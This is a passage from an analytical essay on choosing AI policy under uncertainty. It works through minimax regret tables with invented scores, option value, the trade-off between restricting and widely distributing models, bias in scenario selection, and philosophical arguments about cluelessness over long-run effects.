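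If most rules do agree, a government could start on these abilities before deciding how much risk to accept. The evidence for this is thin. The team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and considers its ranking tentative. Another limitation is that the study covers sudden crises, while a slow loss of income or influence might never trigger an emergency response.

### A regret table

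A simpler way to choose between broad strategies, which doesn't require probabilities, is to compare their regret. A strategy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best strategy for that future. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Gains spread unaided | Gains concentrate, but reversibly | Power locks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 40 | 0 |
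| Share early | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Slow down | 60 | 60 | 70 |

If gains spread unaided, accelerating is best, so sharing early has a regret of 10 and slowing down has a regret of 40. The regrets in the other columns are calculated the same way.

| Policy | Gains spread unaided | Gains concentrate, but reversibly | Power locks in | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
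| Share early | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Sharing early has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the policy to choose under the minimax regret rule. It is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it does nearly as well as the best policy in the other two.

Someone who is willing to use probabilities can check how confident an accelerationist would have to be. Let p be the chance that gains spread unaided, and let the two bad futures be equally likely. The expected scores are

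accelerate: 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p

share early: 90p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 20p.

Accelerating is better only if 60p is more than 50, so p must exceed 83%. People can use this result without agreeing on the exact value of p. Someone who thinks p is 30% and someone who thinks it is 75% should both prefer to share early.

They do have to agree on the scores, and changing one score can change which option is best. Suppose sharing early does little to prevent lock-in, and scores 20 there instead of 60. Its maximum regret rises to 50, so the minimax rule now picks slowing down, as it does for any score below 30. On expected value, slowing down is then best if p is below 33%, sharing early is best between 33% and 75%, and accelerating is best above that. The argument has moved from how likely lock-in is to whether public funds and similar measures would prevent it, which researchers can at least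 study.

### Keeping options open

The table treats each policy as a single, permanent choice. Real governments can often wait, learn and choose again, but only while their earlier choices are reversible. Economists call the value of being able to choose later "option value". Option value was also a theme of the earlier two-exit example, where a society could recover only if lock-in had not happened first.

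Suppose a government could hand its police and army over to AI, but could never take them back. The handover has a 60% chance of turning out well, which is worth 100, and a 40% chance of being worth 0. Keeping human forces is worth 50. Handing over now has an expected value of 60, so it looks better than refusing.

But suppose that five more years of research would reveal whether the systems are safe, and that handing over safely after the delay is worth 90. If the systems are safe, the government goes ahead and gets 90. If they aren't, it keeps its human forces and gets 50. Waiting is worth

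0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

That beats both alternatives, and would still beat handing over now even if the delay cut the benefit of safe systems from 100 to 67.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to the contest between the United States and its rivals. They argue that the United States should make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however AI develops and leave its leaders as many long-term options as possible, rather than put winning the AI race above everything else or restrict the pace of progress.

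Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. If a government waits five years and the research is still as ambiguous as it was at the start, it has only lost time. Delay can also close options. A rival may lock in its own position first, and people who die of a disease that AI would have cured can't benefit from a wiser decision later.

### Control against distribution

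A policy that guards against one bad future can make another more likely. Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes this as a tension between control and distribution. A government may want to restrict powerful models to a few trusted users in order to stop terrorists or a rogue AI, but it may also want as many people as possible to have them so that a small group can't take over.

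Two of the Centre for Future Generations' endings show the two failures. In "Decentralised mayhem", the open model lets criminals attack companies and city governments. In "Silicon blackmail", a crisis over faked media pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and a few companies later control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. A ban on open models might prevent the first outcome and help to cause the second.

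The regret table doesn't show this because it has only one column for lock-in. Suppose restricted access scores 80 if the main danger is misuse and 20 if it is a power grab, while open access scores the reverse. Each has a maximum regret of 60. If someone can design a mixed policy that scores 60 in both cases, its maximum regret would be 20, so it would be much safer than either.

Barak tries to keep restrictions narrow and aimed at measurable risks. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, so he wants it widely available there. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions as a way to allow time for better vaccines and checks on DNA orders. He also wants courts, legislatures and journalists to have their own strong AI to monitor the government. His preference for wide release fits the interests of his employer, OpenAI, which sells access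 to its models. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Barak thinks that if things go badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" in which no single failure is decisive. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies keep it for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the government stops the public release of new models and keeps the best ones for research and defence. China responds with a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Nearly every step is a reaction to a real harm, and several would look like sensible precautions to someone preparing for only one scenario.

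### Who chooses the futures

All of these methods depend on which futures the analyst includes. Of the 15 national planning scenarios the United States drew up, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this kind of skew by fixing in advance the questions that divide their scenarios and covering every combination of answers. But someone still has to choose the questions, and the researchers concede that their collection fits fast AI progress better than slow progress.

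The regret table has the same weakness. Khosla, who fears losing the race to China, would want a fourth column for the scenario in which an authoritarian rival overtakes a country that slowed down. If accelerating scores 80 there, sharing early 70 and slowing down 10, the maximum regret of slowing down rises from 40 to 70. Sharing early still has the lowest maximum regret, but other authors could easily have produced a table in which it didn't.

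Minimax regret is especially sensitive to which futures are included, because it ignores how likely each one is. For example, we could add a future with a one-in-a-million chance in which only very fast AI progress can stop some disaster, so that accelerating scores 100, sharing early 20 and slowing down 0. The maximum regrets become 70 for accelerating, 80 for sharing early and 100 for slowing down, so the rule now recommends accelerating. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that precaution lets people defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

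The obvious remedy of leaving out futures below some level of probability still requires the analyst to estimate probabilities. Britain's national risk assessment has such a threshold and a two-year horizon for emerging risks. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these rules exclude the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI presents.

The rule can also switch its recommendation from one policy to another because of a third that it rejects, which seems wrong. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, added to the original table with scores of 0, 0 and 110, would have a maximum regret of 100, so the rule would reject it. But adding the ban would raise the best score under lock-in from 70 to 110, which would increase every other policy's regret in that column by 40. The maximum regret of sharing early would rise to 50 and that of slowing down would stay at 40, so the rule would switch to slowing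 down.

Minimax regret is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for reaching a final verdict. The 83% threshold is more informative, because people can use it to see what they would have to believe to disagree.

### Whether anyone can estimate the long run

Some philosophers doubt that we can evaluate the distant effects of our actions. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. The act looks good, but one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost any action changes who meets whom and which children are born, so its largest effects may be impossible to foresee.

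Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such effects don't matter to a decision. The bandit had no more reason to expect a future tyrant among the woman's descendants than a future benefactor, so the two possibilities cancel out. But Greaves thinks the problem is harder when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

Sharing early looks like such a case. A public fund that owns a fifth of all capital would protect workers in the 2040s, and might keep power dispersed for centuries. It would also tempt a future dictator, who could use it to control the whole economy. The two effects do not cancel by symmetry, because each has its own causes.

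Robust decision making doesn't solve this problem, because it can do without probabilities but still needs a score for every outcome. Using a range of probabilities doesn't solve it either. If the evidence is compatible with any p from 60% to 95%, sharing early is better for some of those values and accelerating is better for the others. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that our evidence about the long run is often vague in this way, so we can't say which of two actions has better expected effects.

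The objection is much weaker over a few decades. We have wage records, tax data and trials of cash payments, and we can be fairly sure of the benefit of a policy that keeps people housed in 2035. A government could reasonably limit its scores to the lifetimes of people now alive, although it would then ignore most of what makes permanent lock-in worse than a long dictatorship.

Cluelessness can also be a reason to avoid lock-in. People who can't tell which distant future is best have some reason to leave the choice to later generations, who will know more. But this assumes those generations will also choose better, and someone clueless about the long run can't be sure of that either.
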